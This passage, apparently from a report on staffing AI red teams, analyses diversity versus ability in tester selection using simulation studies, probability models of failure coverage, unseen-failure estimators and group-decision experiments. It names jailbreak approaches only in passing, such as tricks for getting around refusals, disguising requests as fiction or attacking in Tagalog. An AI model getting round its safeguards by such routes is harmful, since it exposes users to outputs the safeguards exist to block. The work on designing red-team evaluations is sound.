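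Hong and Page rank the agents on the same ring that the group then searches, but a company has to choose testers by their results on earlier systems. If performance on one ring didn't carry over to another, the top scorers from the old ring would be only average on the new one. Their lists would still be alike, so the company would lose variety without gaining ability.

To find out what happens when success does carry over, Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother. They gave random values to only some of the positions and filled in the rest along straight lines between those values, so a position with a high value usually has neighbours with high values. With a smoothing factor of 5, the random values are about five positions apart on average.

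They then created pairs of rings with the same smoothness, scored all 1,320 agents on both, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in scores on one ring that scores on the other can predict. It rises suddenly as soon as the rings have some smoothness and is highest at about the point where random groups lose their lead. Comparing the two halves of a single ring gave nearly the same result.

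On smoothed rings, some jumps are useful everywhere. At a smoothing factor of 1, 99.9 per cent of the top agents have a jump of 1, compared with 22 per cent on random rings, because an agent that can move one step at a time can climb any slope to its peak. At a factor of 6, 99.9 per cent also have a jump of 12, the longest available, which gives the best chance of crossing a valley.

Random groups score higher than groups of the best agents up to a smoothing factor of about 4, and lower on smoother rings. At a factor of 6, the group of the best agents scores 0.760 and the random group 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1. This lead is less than a fifth of random groups' lead on random rings, but Grim and colleagues find that the best agents lead consistently at smoothing factors above about 4.

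Nine similar agents can beat nine varied ones that together have nearly every jump length, probably because agents only move clockwise. On a smooth ring, a jump of 2 or 3 can carry the group past a peak to a point that is higher than where it stood but lower than the peak, and the group can't go back. Grim and colleagues use this overshooting to explain why, at a smoothing factor of 3, none of the top agents has a jump of 2, 3 or 4. A random group usually includes such jumps.

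But the winner depends on more than carry-over. At a smoothing factor of 1, nearly all the top agents already share the jump of 1, yet random groups still win. Random groups also regain the lead when longer jumps are available. At a factor of 8, the best agents win if jumps go up to 12, but random agents win if they go up to 24. As a rough rule, random groups win when the longest available jump is at least three times the smoothing factor.

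### A task that rewards skill

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021), in *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving*, argue that Hong and Page's task has too little structure for ability to mean anything. One search method can be better than another only if the problem has a pattern it can exploit. They therefore add a staircase, a series of positions with steadily rising values, to the random ring. If the steps are 5 and 12 positions apart, an agent needs jumps of both sizes to climb it.

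This gives ability a clear meaning and lets Reijula and Kuorikoski vary the difficulty by changing how many different jumps the staircase requires. When it requires three, one agent can have all of them, and groups of the highest scorers generally beat random groups. Their lead shrinks as the groups grow, and with more than ten members there is no significant difference. When both the group and the number of required jumps are large, random groups do slightly better. An agent can have only three jump lengths, so no agent can climb a staircase that requires five alone, and a team of similar agents may also lack one of the jumps.

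In their 2022 paper, Reijula and Kuorikoski also simulated an older model by Hong and Page, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions and an agent improves it by reversing some of them. Solutions again had random values. With random starting points and no fixed order for trying the reversals, neither random teams nor teams of high scorers did systematically better. So even when high scorers have no real skill, a random team does not necessarily do better. It also needs to reach solutions that the high scorers cannot, and in this model an extra method adds little. When the group started from the same point as the individual test and applied the methods in the same order, the high scorers did clearly better, because the test had already measured performance on the same task.

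### Team size and ways of working

Grim and colleagues tried groups of three, six and nine agents. The best agents did better relative to random ones when groups were smaller. A team of three has less room for members who contribute little, and the best agents in a team of nine mostly repeat one another.

They also replaced the relay with a tournament, in which all members search from the same position and the best position anyone finds becomes the next starting point. Hong and Page had reported that their findings did not seem to depend on this choice. That is true on random rings, but on smoother ones Grim and colleagues found that the tournament strongly favours random groups when jumps can be longer than 10. A plausible reason is that one member's bad jump no longer moves the whole group if another member finds a better position.

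Teams can mix top scorers with random members. *Revisiting Plato's Cave* (Landemore and Sakai, 2024), a conference draft that reviews ten follow-up studies, reports the best mixtures from *Diversity and Democracy*, by Holman, Berger and colleagues. On the smoother rings, the best team of nine working in relay had 80 to 90 per cent experts, meaning agents whose success carries over, and the rest were random. In a tournament, the best team had 30 to 50 per cent experts. Grim and colleagues likewise found that mixed groups often do better than groups of only one kind.

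Landemore and Sakai conclude that the general pattern is robust: diverse groups generally do better on unpredictable problems and experts on predictable ones. The studies are not fully independent, though. Grim, Singer and Holman, working in overlapping teams, wrote four of them using the same basic program, and a fifth builds on Singer's version of it.

All of these models also leave out things that affect real teams. The agents in the ring simulation see the same positions in the same order and differ only in how they search. Hong and Page acknowledge that people who represent a problem differently may not understand each other's solutions, and suggest that a firm might hire people with similar representations and varied methods. Mayo-Wilson, in *Comments on “Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes”*, objects that adding people can make a real team worse, whereas in these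 models it never does. That isn't quite true of the relay. Suppose two agents have reached a value of 20 and would find 100 in the next round. If a third agent takes its turn first, it may move the group further on to a value of 30, from which none of them can find a higher one. But he is right that the models leave out meetings, misunderstandings and extra salaries.

### Which case AI failures resemble

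Mayo-Wilson mainly asks how anyone could know which kind of ring a real problem resembles. He imagines someone hiring explorers for the American West in the late 18th century. Rugged country calls for varied specialists and gentle country for the best mapmakers who can hike, but nobody knows which kind they will find until the explorers have been there. A company about to test a new chatbot is in a similar position.

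The company can make progress without a map of the failures, because it can measure carry-over from the testers' results alone. It can check whether testers who succeed on one model also succeed on the next, and whether testers who succeed with one harm also succeed with other harms on the same model. A tester's skill could carry over in one of these ways but not the other. The pharmacist's knowledge of doses should help her with any medical chatbot, but it won't help her get a chatbot to write malware. A trick for getting around refusals might work for many harms on one model and stop working when the company trains the next.

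To test this, a company could have the same people attack two models, with equal hours, access and instructions, and count the distinct failures each person finds on each model. Attack success rate would be a poor substitute, because a tester can raise it by repeating one attack that works. If the correlation between the two counts is 0.7, the first count predicts about half of the variation in the second; if it is 0.2, it predicts 4 per cent. Comparing each person's counts for two harms on one model would correspond to comparing the two halves of a single ring.

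Counts from a short session are noisy, which could make the carry-over look weaker than it is. The company should therefore first check how well a tester's results on one half of a task predict their results on the other half. Inviting back only the most successful testers could also hide a correlation, even if ability matters a great deal, because those testers may be too similar in ability.

If success hardly carries over, past results are a poor reason to hire someone, and the company should recruit for variety in methods. If it carries over strongly, a good record is worth paying for, but the company still has to check whether its top testers find the same failures, since the best agents on the ring lost because they were similar. Drawing testers at random would not guarantee variety either. In the simulation every possible list is equally likely, but Mayo-Wilson points out that people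 with similar education and professional training probably approach problems in similar ways. If most applicants learned to attack chatbots from the same tutorials, a random team will mostly try what is in the tutorials.

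## A probability model of who finds which failures

A company that knew every tester's finding profile could calculate how many distinct failures any team would find on average, without settling whether diversity or ability matters more in general.

Suppose a pharmacist has a 90 per cent chance of finding a chatbot's dosing failure in a day, and a nurse has a 50 per cent chance. If they work separately, both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the pair finds it with probability 0.95. Repeating this for every failure and adding up the results gives the expected number of distinct finds:

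E = Σᵢ [1 − Πₘ (1 − pₘᵢ)]

Here pₘᵢ is the chance that member m finds failure i. The product over members is the chance that everyone misses failure i, and the sum is over all failures. Dividing E by the number of failures gives the expected coverage.

A tester who spots one wrong dose will probably check other doses too, but this does not change the average, because expected values add even when finds are correlated. The formula does require that, for any given failure, whether one member finds it does not affect another member's chances of finding it.

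The formula also works for automated attackers, with one profile for each configuration. Evaluators often report only the best configuration's attack success rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that other configurations may succeed on other prompts, so all the configurations together can succeed on more prompts than the best one alone.

### One star and three possible partners

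Suppose a chatbot has 20 failures, ten of type A (say, wrong drug doses) and ten of type B (leaks of private data). The company's best tester finds each A failure with probability 0.8 and each B failure with probability 0.1, so she finds 8 + 1 = 9 failures on average. The company can hire one more person and has three candidates.

| Second tester | Chance for each A, each B | Finds alone | Pair finds of type A | Pair finds of type B | Pair finds in all |
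|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another star | 0.8, 0.1 | 9 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 11.5 |
| Weaker, different profile | 0.1, 0.5 | 6 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 13.7 |
| Weaker, similar profile | 0.5, 0.05 | 5.5 | 9 | 1.45 | 10.45 |

The second star finds nine failures alone but adds only 2.5 to the first star's total, while the tester with the different profile finds six alone and adds 4.7. After the first star has finished, each A failure remains with probability 0.2 and each B failure with probability 0.9, so a partner's chance of finding a B failure adds 4.5 times as much as the same chance of finding an A failure. The two weaker candidates find nearly the same number of failures alone, but one adds more than three times as many as the other.

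Adding more stars doesn't help much. Four stars together find 13.4 failures, still fewer than the star and her different partner. Five stars find 14.1, more than that pair.

A different profile is not enough. If the partner found each A failure with probability 0.1 and each B failure with probability only 0.2, the pair would find 11.0 failures, and the company should hire the second star. The two hires are equally good when the partner's probability of finding each B failure is about 0.26. That partner would find about 3.6 failures alone, 40 per cent of the star's total, so in this example the company can give up a lot of ability for the right kind of difference.

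### Why the second star disappoints

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) worked out the general rule in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They define a fault's difficulty for a detection procedure, such as running tests or reading the code, as the chance that the procedure misses it. In a red team, each kind of tester corresponds to a procedure.

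The idea came from software for tasks such as flight control, where engineers had separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different occasions. Experiments did not support this, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that the assumption of independent failures is untenable. Some situations, such as landing in turbulent wind shear, are hard for every team to program for. If one version fails, the situation was probably hard, so the others are more likely to fail too.

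The same happens with the two stars. A star misses a randomly chosen failure with probability 0.55. If the misses were independent, both stars would miss it with probability 0.55² = 0.3025. But a failure that one star has missed is probably of type B, and the other star misses those nine times in ten. The true chance is the average of 0.2² and 0.9², which is 0.425. The excess, 0.1225, is the variance of the star's difficulty across the 20 failures. Littlewood and colleagues prove this in general:

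- Two runs of one method both miss a random fault with probability (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.
- Two different methods both miss it with probability (average difficulty of the one × average difficulty of the other) + covariance of the two difficulties.

A variance can't be negative, so a second run of the same method never does better than independence predicts. It matches that prediction only if every fault is equally hard for the method to find. The covariance between two methods is positive when the same faults are hard for both, and negative when the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other. The star and her different partner have a covariance of −0.07, so they both miss a random failure with probability 0.385 − 0.07 = 0.315. For the star and the similar tester, the covariance is about +0.08 and the probability is 0.48.

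The stars miss the same failures because those failures are hard for both. This happens even if they work separately and neither changes the other's chance of finding any particular failure.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two simulated programs. They trained some computer science students to check the code and others to test how the programs behaved, and the results cover 27 checkers and 36 testers. The table shows the share of faults that a pair would miss across both programs. The students worked alone, so the pairs are nominal groups whose results were calculated, not observed.

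| Pair | Missed if misses were independent | Missed according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 18.1% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| One checker and one tester | 20.6% | 18.9% |

Checkers were better than testers on average, but a checker and a tester together beat two checkers. This also held on the first program alone, where the covariance was slightly positive. So two methods can be worth combining even if they tend to have trouble with the same faults.

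### When the mixed pair must win

Let a and b be the chances that two testers miss a given failure. Since (a − b)² is never negative, ab is never more than the average of a² and b². Adding this up over all failures shows that a mixed pair is expected to miss no more failures than the average for two copies of one tester and two copies of the other. The difference is half the sum of (a − b)² over all failures.

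Two stars miss 8.5 of the 20 failures, and two copies of the different tester miss 10.6, for an average of 9.55. The squared differences between the two testers' chances of missing each failure add up to 6.5. Subtracting half of that, 3.25, from 9.55 gives 6.3, the number of failures the mixed pair misses.

If both doubled pairs would miss equally many failures, the mixed pair must therefore miss fewer than either, unless the two profiles are identical. Littlewood and colleagues prove this and extend it to more methods. If an organisation has no reason to prefer any method to another, alone or in combination, it should divide its runs among them as evenly as possible. With three methods and five runs, for example, that means using two methods twice and the third once.

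If one doubled pair is better than the other, the mixed pair is better than both only if the sum of squared differences is larger than the gap between the two doubled pairs. For the star and the different tester, the sum is 6.5 and the gap is 2.1, so the mixed pair is better. For the star and the similar tester, the sum is 0.9 and the gap is 3.0, so the company should double the star.

Choosing a partner by looking for negative covariance can fail. The partner with chances of 0.1 and 0.2 has negative covariance with the star, but the second star is still the better choice. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point with a projection from the railway results. For a hypothetical new program in which two classes of fault are equally common, they calculate that two testers would miss 19.2 per cent of faults and a mixed pair 19.4 per cent. The principle is right, but the projection illustrates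 it poorly because it uses the average difficulty of each class. As they explain, averaging hides the differences within a class and makes a doubled method look better than it is. They also publish the same projection from the individual faults, in which two testers miss 23.4 per cent and the mixed pair misses 19.5 per cent.

The other shortcut is to combine people of equal ability. Suppose a more rounded tester finds each A failure with probability 0.55 and each B failure with probability 0.35. Alone she finds nine failures, as many as the star. She and the star together find 13.25, but two rounded testers find 13.75. Two rounded testers miss fewer of the same failures than two testers who share a specialty, so two similar people can be a good team if each searches widely.

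When one method is weaker than the other, Littlewood and colleagues suggest giving it more time until the two are comparable. For a red team, this could mean paying for an extra day from a weaker tester who uses different methods, which may be cheaper than looking for a better tester.

The sums so far count every failure equally. Littlewood and colleagues also prove their results with each fault weighted by how often it makes the program fail in use. Weighting can change which team scores higher. If each A failure matters ten times as much as each B failure, two stars score 9.79 and the star with her different partner scores 8.75. The choice of team therefore depends on how the company weights harms as well as on who finds what.

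### A curve that is too optimistic

Usability researchers, who look for features of a product that confuse its users, have a simpler formula that doesn't require profiles. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, analysed 11 interfaces that test users had tried out or evaluators had inspected. They model the number of distinct problems that i people find as

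Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

where N is the number of problems in the interface and λ is the chance that an average person finds an average problem. The value of λ was 0.12 for a suite of office programs and 0.58 when people with expertise in both usability and voice systems inspected a telephone banking service. The mean was 0.31. At that rate five people would find 84 per cent of the problems, and a popular rule that five users are enough grew out of this result.

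The star finds nine of 20 failures, so her λ is 0.45. The formula predicts that two stars find 20 × (1 − 0.55²) = 13.95 failures, which is 2.45 more than the 11.5 they do find. This error equals the variance from the difficulty model times the number of failures, 0.1225 × 20. The error grows to 4.9 for five stars, who find 14.1 failures when the formula predicts 19.0. The formula would be exact for a tester who found every failure with the same probability of 0.45.

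Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to find than others. They argue that a single rate is still enough, because adding together several independent Poisson processes, a standard model of events that occur at random, gives another Poisson process. That is true of the total number of finds, but the number of repeats among them depends on how skill is distributed. Two stars make 18 finds on average, of which 6.5 are repeats because the stars concentrate on type A. If their skill were spread evenly over the 20 failures, they would still make 18 finds on average, but only about four would be repeats.

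The curve nevertheless fitted most of their data very well. Nielsen and Landauer chose N and λ to match each study, so the curve can flatten out where the data do even when N is too low. For the banking service, the curve for 31 evaluators without usability training flattened out at 12 problems, although 16 were known. Nielsen and Landauer report that the model slightly underestimates N for most interfaces. They also mention that the formula can push the estimate of N up, because it treats two people who find 10 and 20 problems as if they had found 15 each, which overstates their overlap. A good fit to the problems already found is therefore weak evidence of how many remain.

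### Estimating what nobody has found yet

The log of a red-team exercise gives a rough idea of how many failures the testers missed. If they keep finding the same failures, there are probably few left that are equally easy to find, but if most failures in the log have come up only once, there are probably many more.

Ecologists face the same problem when they count species. The statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of unseen species from the number seen exactly once, f₁, and the number seen exactly twice, f₂. Her estimate is f₁²/(2f₂), times a factor that is close to one for large samples. Suppose a red team has found 40 failures, 18 of them once and 6 of them twice. The estimate is 18²/(2 × 6) = 27 more failures, so the team has found at most about 60 per cent of the total.

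The estimate of 27 unseen failures is a minimum. If every failure were equally easy to find, the formula would be right on average. When some failures are harder to find than others, the formula underestimates the expected number of unseen failures, because of the same kind of inequality that favours a mixed pair over the average of two doubled pairs. But the minimum is itself uncertain, because it depends on a few rare finds. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use the method in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search has missed. They prefer a bias-corrected version, f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which gives 22 with the red team's numbers.

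Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on many automatically generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an insect an ecologist has caught, and the path it takes through the software corresponds to the insect's species. Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 twice. By Chao's formula, the fuzzer had found an estimated 77.6 per cent of all paths. Twelve hours later, only 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the estimate was 97.9 per cent.

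After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. The total implied by the 12-hour figures was about 6,370. So an estimate that is on average no higher than the true total can still be much too high in a particular run. The fuzzer also doesn't sample at random, because what it has already found affects which inputs it tries next. Even so, Böhme found that the estimates became more accurate as the fuzzer generated more inputs.

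A team can also use the log to estimate how likely the next successful attack is to reveal a new failure. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of failures seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If the 40 failures came up in 150 successful attacks, and 18 of them came up only once, the estimate is 18/150, or about 12 per cent.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered*, argue that when a company decides whether to release a product, the probability that a user encounters an undiscovered defect matters more than the number of defects remaining. Ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. They show that their estimate of this probability is too high on average, which is the safer error, but it can be too low for any one sample. In their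 simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value only 53 per cent of the time.

Their meaning also depends on who does the sampling. If the reports come from ordinary users, 12 per cent is an estimate of what the next user will encounter, but if they come from a red team, it is an estimate of what the next attack by the same sort of tester will reveal. Patients may ask the chatbot very different things from those testers.

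These estimates can't fairly compare a varied team with a uniform one, because low overlap can mean that many failures remain or just that the testers have different skills. With two testers, the usual estimate of the total number of failures is the number one found times the number the other found, divided by the number both found. The two stars overlap on 6.5 failures on average, so the estimated total is 9 × 9/6.5 = 12.5. The star and her different partner overlap on 1.3, which gives 9 × 6/1.3 = 41.5. The true total is 20 for both pairs. A company using these estimates would think the two stars had found 92 per cent of the failures and the mixed pair only 33 per cent, when the true figures are 57.5 and 68.5 per cent.

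### Failures that no member can find

Suppose the chatbot has ten more failures that appear only in Tagalog, and nobody on the team speaks it. They add nothing to the expected number of finds. None will appear once or twice in the log, so Chao's formula will still give 27 missing failures, as it would if there were a thousand such failures. Böhme therefore limits his claims to the inputs his fuzzer can generate. Spangher and colleagues say their estimate covers what their sampling process has not yet drawn, and leaves out "what no sampling process could ever find".

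Security tools can have such a blind spot. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compares nine scanners that search web applications for exposed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Of 194 known credentials, 27 (14 per cent) turned up only in manual analysis. The true share could be higher, because credentials that both the scanners and the analysts missed are not among the 194.

A company can plant failures, as the railway researchers did, so that it knows the total and can count how many the team finds. But people can only plant failures they have thought of, and the failures that worry a company most may be ones it has not thought of.

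### Where a red team departs from the model

A shared log breaks the assumption that testers work independently, which can help or hurt. If the second star reads what the first has found and spends less time on wrong doses, her chance of finding each type B failure might rise from 0.1 to 0.2 without making her worse at type A. The pair would then find 12.4 failures instead of 11.5. If she instead spends the day on variations of the first star's best attack, and her chance on type B falls to zero, the pair finds 10.6.

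Sharing also distorts the estimates of what remains. Testers who avoid each other's finds leave many failures with a single entry, which raises the estimate, while testers who copy each other lower it. One person's attempts also depend on each other, because a skilled attacker adjusts each prompt to the last reply. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) assumes roughly independent trials when calculating how much a test can show about a model's safety, and calls the effect of adaptive attacks the most important open question for those results.

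The model also requires someone to decide when two finds are the same failure. A wrong dose for a toddler and a wrong dose for a teenager could be one failure or two. Suppose a reviewer of the log with 40 failures decides that six of the 18 single finds are three failures that came up twice. The team has then found 37 failures, 12 of them once and nine of them twice, and Chao's estimate of how many are missing drops from 27 to 8. A reviewer could produce either figure from the same log without making an obvious mistake.

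It is hard to know in advance which failures each tester is likely to find. Kaur points out that the rate at which a test elicits harm depends on the model, the testing procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method. Past results also give no information about anyone's chance of finding a failure that is not yet on the company's list.

Littlewood and colleagues suggest measuring how often each method finds each class of fault, since classes recur from one program to the next and individual faults seldom do. Their railway data, grouped into only two classes, gave an estimate of 18.8 per cent of faults missed by a mixed pair, almost the same as the 18.9 per cent calculated from individual faults. For a uniform pair of two checkers, the class averages gave 20.7 per cent instead of 24.4. A company that recorded results for dosing errors and privacy leaks as classes,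 but not for each failure within them, would probably judge mixed pairs about right and uniform pairs too favourably. It would also have to guess how common each class is in the new chatbot. Studies of software testers and bug hunters provide some measured profiles.

Finally, finding a failure requires both eliciting it and recognising it. Nielsen and Landauer noticed this in usability tests, where a user has to run into a problem and the experimenter has to realise it. They warn that finds may not be independent if the same experimenter watches every session. A red team has a similar problem if one person reviews everyone's logs. Suppose each of two testers elicits a stereotype with probability 0.8, and the reviewer has a 0.5 chance of being someone who sees it as a problem. Each tester then has a 0.4 chance of a find that counts, and the formula gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 for the pair. The true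 chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.48, because both testers depend on the same reviewer, and hiring more testers can never raise it above 0.5.

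## Experiments and meta-analyses on teams of people

The probability model describes people who search separately, but most advice about diverse teams is about people who work together. In *Making the Difference*, a well-known article for managers, Page (2007) uses the "diversity trumps ability" theorem to argue that diversity matters more than ability once people are good enough for the job. He advises firms to hire able people with varied training, experience and identities, and to use outside consultants, who he says need only be "moderately capable and different".

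### From a theorem to a hiring policy

Page warns that his results are theoretical, not empirical, and that firms have to balance ability against diversity. As a cautionary example, he cites the 1984 basketball draft, in which the Portland Trail Blazers chose a centre over Michael Jordan because they already had good players in the positions he could fill.

Page also calls identity a crude proxy for how people think, and warns that recruiting African American engineers from the same university and summer internship may add little variety in thinking. He expects identity to matter more for public policy, where life experience shapes how people see the issues, than for technical problems. In a red team, identity would then be more useful for finding offensive stereotypes than for extracting hidden instructions, though this is a prediction rather than a finding.

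Page's most practical suggestion is to test how applicants think. He describes a consulting company that asks applicants to estimate the annual sales of a household product such as batteries, and looks at how they divide up the buyers. One applicant might think of families with young boys and another of campers. Both have shown competence, and the company would want some of each. Similarly, a red team could ask applicants to list the first ten things they would try on a chatbot, and hire people whose lists are good but different.

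Page argues that people can combine their methods, so he does not see diversity mainly as insurance, like a varied portfolio of shares. Two methods give three ways to attack a problem (the first, the second and both together), and three methods give seven. If an engineer knows how to disguise a request as fiction and a nurse knows Tagalog, together they can try fiction in Tagalog. But some combinations are useless, and people discover the useful ones only if they share what they know. Page agrees that diverse teams "need to interact". His advice therefore depends on how well people exchange knowledge when they meet, which psychologists have tested.

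### What groups leave out of the conversation

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had students read about three imaginary candidates for student president and then choose the best one in groups of four. There were 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A was the best, with twice as many points in his favour as each of the others. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that each member got a misleading picture, although the group as a whole had all the information. The table shows one way they did this.

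| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 8 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative | 4 positive, 8 neutral, 4 negative |
| What each member read | 2 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative | 4 positive, 5 neutral, 1 negative |

Each of the four members had read a different pair of A's eight strengths, so they could have reconstructed his full profile by sharing what they knew. Stasser and Titus had told them that their information might differ. Of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything, 83 per cent chose A, compared with 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information. In the groups whose information favoured B, discussion raised the share of members who preferred B from 61 to 75 per cent.

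Stasser and Titus give two reasons. People tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each of four members independently mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, and a fact that only one knows comes up with probability 0.3. This is the same formula as for the expected number of finds, but here it works against the group, because the facts the group most needs to hear are the ones only one member knows.

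Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, ran a smaller experiment of the same type, in which groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They found that decision quality depended only on how much the groups discussed the facts that a single member knew.

A red team is more exposed to this problem when judging a system than when attacking one. Suppose four people have tested the medical chatbot for a week. All of them have seen it refuse to write malware and answer common questions about doses correctly, and each has also seen one serious failure that the others missed. If they talk mostly about what they have all seen, they may recommend releasing the chatbot despite having found four serious failures between them. A merged log prevents this only if someone reads it. The experiments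 suggest that a meeting to judge a system should start with the failures that only one person has logged.

### When disagreement helps

Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more information if their members disagreed at the start. To test this, they divided the facts so that two members would lean towards B and the other two towards C. The disagreement did not help. Twelve per cent of these groups chose A, compared with 24 per cent of the groups whose members all had information favouring B.

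*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested the idea more directly. Students chose one of four applicants for an airline pilot job. Each student first read some of the facts and stated a preference, and the experimenters then formed groups of three based on those preferences. This table covers the 135 groups in the analysis.

| Before the discussion | Number of groups | Chose the best applicant |
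|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
| All preferred the same wrong applicant | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, while unanimous groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 per cent. The decision did not depend on whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different applicants.

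Among groups whose members all started out wrong, 12 of 46 succeeded when the members disagreed, compared with 2 of 28 when they agreed. The difference is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. The experimenters sorted people by their preferences, so the groups may also have differed in other ways. Groups gained more from having a member who was right, but 38 per cent of those groups still outvoted that member or talked them round.

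The students in this experiment had all read equally balanced sets of facts, and they disagreed because they weighed those facts differently, not because their backgrounds differed. The result therefore supports including people who disagree about a system, but it doesn't show that a demographically or professionally mixed team will disagree more.

### Four people talking and four people apart

None of these groups had to produce anything new. Generating ideas is closer to red teaming, because the group keeps every idea, just as a red team keeps every failure. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers tested this by comparing groups whose members talked to each other with nominal groups, whose members worked alone, and counted each repeated idea once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*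 (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. The nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why. In the first, 48 schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. When the boys expected the researchers to assess them individually, groups of four who talked produced 32 different ideas on average, while sets of four who worked apart produced 84 between them. The ideas were of similar quality on average, but the sets who worked apart had more good ones, 13 against 3.

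One possible explanation is free riding, since people may make less effort when only the group's total counts. Expecting a collective assessment did reduce the number of ideas, but the boys who worked apart still produced far more than those who worked together, 65 ideas against 24. Another is fear of what others will think. In the second experiment, people working alone had fewer ideas when they believed that judges or fellow students would evaluate them. In the third, Diehl and Stroebe varied this fear among people working together and apart, and it did not account for the gap between them.

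In their fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe tested production blocking, their term for people in a conversation having to wait because only one can speak at a time. They put students in separate rooms with microphones and lights that showed when someone else was speaking, and told some of them to speak only when nobody else was. Each group of four had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment.

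| How the four people worked | Different ideas |
|---|---|
| Talked in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, took turns, heard each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, took turns, heard nothing | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignored the lights | 103 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | 106 |

Taking turns cut output by half or more, even when people could not hear each other and so had no reason to feel judged or distracted. People did not run out of time, since groups that shared a room talked for only 73 per cent of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait, which stops them from thinking of new ones. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later examined this in three experiments that simulated the waiting at computer terminals (*Production blocking and idea generation*).

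Each row of the table comes from only three groups, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The 38 and the 56, for example, do not differ significantly. The difference between taking turns and speaking freely is much larger, and it agrees with the earlier experiments. Stroebe and Diehl later reviewed attempts to avoid blocking and found that even the best of them only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone. They think people still believe in group discussion because of an "illusion of group effectivity".

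These experiments did not vary the diversity of the groups, so they don't show whether a mixed group loses less than a uniform one. They do show that a diverse team has to overcome a substantial loss before conversation gives it the extra benefit that Page describes. Four testers sharing one screen can send only one prompt at a time, much like the students who took turns. If they have a screen each and a shared log, nobody has to wait. Software engineers have similarly debated whether code reviewers need to meet.

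The comparison with red teaming is also imperfect because a tester gets a reply to each attack and can build on it, whereas a suggestion about unemployment takes a few seconds to make and nobody checks whether it works. A colleague's advice may help more when a tester has been stuck for an hour than when someone is listing ideas for 15 minutes. Four testers may also soon start finding the same failures, while the number of possible suggestions about unemployment is practically unlimited. The advantage of working apart could therefore be smaller in a red team than the two-to-one ratio in the table.

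### Real and assigned dissent

A red team's members oppose a system because it is their job. Psychologists have compared this kind of assigned dissent with sincere dissent. In an experiment that Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes, each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that the experimenters had written but attributed to three other people. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. The third either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high amount, or argued for a high amount as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from what they believed about the dissenter's motives. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts, and the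 researchers separated the participants' own ideas from those that repeated someone else's.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In their own experiment, they measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. They tested three versions of the devil's advocate, whose real opinion was known to match the assigned position, known to contradict it, or unknown to participants. The sincere dissenter stimulated better results than the devil's advocate in all three. An interview in Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, suggests this is because nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

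Assigned dissent may still be useful. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews concluding that devil's advocates improve group decisions, but note that the improvement may come from the more structured discussion. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* compared 25 groups that used either a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry, in which members debate two opposing plans. The groups with a devil's advocate took longer but based their plans on better assumptions. Both sets of findings could be true, since a devil's advocate may be better than no dissent but worse than a sincere dissenter.

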